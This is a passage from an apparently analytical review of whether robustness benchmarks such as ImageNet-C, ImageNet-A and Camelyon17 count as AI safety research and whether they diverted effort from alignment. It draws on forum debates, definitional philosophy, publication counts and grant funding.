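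A commenter on the post asked how developers decide when to release a system. If a company releases a product once it is 95% reliable, research that gets it there a year sooner brings the release forward a year but doesn't make the released product more reliable. If the company instead weighs reliability against speed, a better robustness method may lead it to release a slower but more reliable product. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than other factors in these decisions that assuming a fixed threshold is roughly right.

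This disagreement bears on whether the benchmark work was useful. If Critch is right, better methods might leave deployed systems no more reliable than before. Settling the disagreement would require comparing how reliable products were at release before and after a robustness method became available, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The existing evidence is about usefulness to researchers and engineers. For example, Camelyon17 revealed a large loss of accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital, and researchers then recovered about half of the loss by varying the colours in training. A hospital could use that knowledge, but the experiment does not show that any patient benefited.

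Critch also criticised alignment research for concentrating too much on one person and one system, and wanted more work on how society governs many systems at once. Critch gave preference learning, a standard alignment topic in which a system learns what people want, the same score as robustness. Another participant in the discussion thought companies also had strong incentives to solve alignment, and put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% even without special efforts to prevent one. If commercial incentives make robustness research redundant, they may make some alignment research redundant too.

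The first commenter also doubted that robustness was such a minor part of the problem. Developers can check that a system behaves acceptably in training, but they need to know that it will keep doing so afterwards. The central question of out-of-distribution robustness is whether it will, and goal misgeneralization is one way it can fail to. The commenter thought many people expected much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognized as a problem if it had appeared in training.

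A calculation in Critch's post shows how demanding the question is. Suppose AI systems carry out some operation a million times, and each time there is a small chance of catastrophe. To be just 55% sure that none of the operations causes one, people need each to be about 99.99994% likely to be safe:

$$0.9999994^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.55$$

A fixed test set of ordinary size cannot establish this. If a classifier labelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs correctly, that would show with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 0.006%. This limit is 100 times too high, and it would apply only to photographs from the same source. Critch's low score therefore seems fair for the benchmarks, but less fair for the question they were meant to address.

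### Metrics and theory

Morgan Rogers, commenting on *Pragmatic AI Safety*, objected to treating safety as a matter of improving scores. Rogers thought this implied that machine learning researchers could make real progress on alignment without changing what they did. Rogers argued that many people already worked by trial and error, and that some of their experience would do more good if applied to theory.

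Woodside replied that mathematical theory had contributed little to deep learning and so was unlikely to make it safe. But he agreed that if trial and error could never make AI safe, people should work on theory despite its poor record. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether dangerous failures will show up in experiments while there is still time to correct them. Rogers also disputed that theory's record was poor, pointing out that people had predicted some failures of machine learning systems from theory before observing them.

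In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues favored measurement and argued that alignment theory is a poor guide to research. Their results partly support this, since there was a reasonable safety argument for ImageNet-A, yet it ranks current models almost exactly as ImageNet does. But the history of goal misgeneralization supports Rogers. In 2019, Mikulik described how a system could competently pursue the wrong goal, before Langosco and colleagues measured this behavior in CoinRun. The accuracy benchmarks of the time could not have revealed it.

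### What counts as AI safety

Two philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compared three definitions of the field:

- The Safety Conception includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems.
- The Catastrophic Conception includes only, or mainly, research on catastrophic harm from future systems.
- The Engineering Conception includes research that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

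Robustness and anomaly detection count as safety research under the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say this research also fits the Engineering Conception, as a way to estimate and improve the reliability of a system's parts. Under the Catastrophic Conception, a researcher would also have to argue that lessons from today's classifiers will apply to much more capable systems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception partly because it explains why people already put such different work in one field, from philosophical arguments about whether AI systems would seek power to experiments on anomaly detection. They also expect it to reduce harm more, because researchers and governments would judge each project by how much harm it could prevent, whereas a narrower definition would rule out some projects, and the experts who understand them, in advance.

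They considered the worry that a broad definition would draw attention away from catastrophic risks. They reply that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority, and that a field that judges projects on their merits will still put this work first if it prevents more harm than other work.

That reply assumes that researchers choose projects by how much harm they prevent. Hendrycks planned to recruit them with interesting problems and prestige, and a benchmark with a public score offers both, whether or not it prevents much harm. A broad field could therefore neglect catastrophic risks even if everyone in it accepted the Safety Conception. The definition may still be right, but accepting it doesn't guarantee that the field won't be diverted from alignment.

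The phrase "aimed at" is also hard to apply to the benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote about safety-critical applications, while *Natural Adversarial Examples* did not mention AI safety. If a paper's stated aim determines whether it is safety research, ImageNet-C qualifies and ImageNet-A may not, although engineers can use either to look for dangerous weaknesses. If private motives determine it, the answer may differ between co-authors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticize the Catastrophic Conception because it could include one paper and exclude another with similar experiments, only because the first mentions future systems. Their own definition has a milder form of this problem.

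Critch's vocabulary avoids some of the dispute. Critch used "AI safety" for avoiding risks of any size, from a car crash to extinction, and "AI existential safety" for the extreme cases, so someone can call a corruption benchmark safety research without implying anything about extinction. However, people often use "AI safety" for both. In the comments on *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), one reader objected to the idea of a single AI system that would stop anyone from ever building a misaligned AGI. The reader preferred to see safety as a continuing process with several layers, including monitoring, robustness and alignment, and cited Hendrycks.

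The benchmark work has a good claim to be called safety research in the ordinary sense, because silent failures under distribution shift can hurt people. But that doesn't necessarily mean its scores measure how safe a system is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They recommend that benchmark builders work out what a test can and cannot measure and connect its score to real-world risks.

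### Papers, laws and grants

Showing that the benchmarks displaced alignment work would require evidence that particular people or grants would otherwise have gone to alignment. Publication counts can't provide that evidence directly, but they show what happened to the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences by title and abstract.

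| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, the count includes 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training and 298 on adversarial robustness. Even if the early robustness work held back alignment research, alignment research still grew very quickly afterwards. It might have grown faster or started sooner without the competition.

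The classifier also put reliability in a separate category from safety, so the count probably leaves out many papers on corruptions and out-of-distribution detection. The count therefore cannot show whether researchers moved between those subjects and alignment.

The figures are more useful for judging recruitment. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, about 16% were (150 of the 954 papers with available text), so most of the growth came from researchers outside the established safety community. Hendrycks had hoped for this, but the benchmarks may have had little to do with it. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more obvious cause than image test sets that had been available for years.

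Broader definitions of safety research give far larger paper counts. A study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found more than 15,000 papers in research clusters related to AI safety, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The study's robustness category covers systems that seem to work well in general but fail in certain circumstances, which describes most of the benchmark results. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Who cares about trust?* counted 29,858 articles over five years in 18 clusters on trustworthy AI, and robustness was among the most common topics.

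These studies cover different venues and years, so their totals are not directly comparable with the conference count, which included only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, when many of the benchmarks appeared. Someone who heard that there were 15,000 papers on AI safety could easily conclude that many people were working on alignment. This supports the complaint that a broad label hides how little alignment work there was, but it does not show whether the label reduced that work.

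Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness, although it does not specify a benchmark or a passing score. Critch thought technical research helps existential safety mainly by showing that such requirements are achievable, which makes it harder for companies to call them unreasonable. Published robustness methods could help in this way even if companies would have developed similar ones privately.

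Grants offer the most direct evidence that money meant for risks from advanced AI went to robustness. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a related foundation. NSF wrote in the call for proposals that safety requires robustness to extreme events and human monitoring for anomalous behaviour. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the programme as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, which went to only 11 projects in the first year, or about $1 million each, according to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab.

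Whether this programme displaced alignment work depends on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. That funder's choices matter because *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found it credited in 120 safety papers, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder. But the programme was meant to fund more than new benchmarks. According to its call for proposals, a fixed test set gives only limited assurance under unprecedented conditions. It sought systems whose safety could be established with high confidence.
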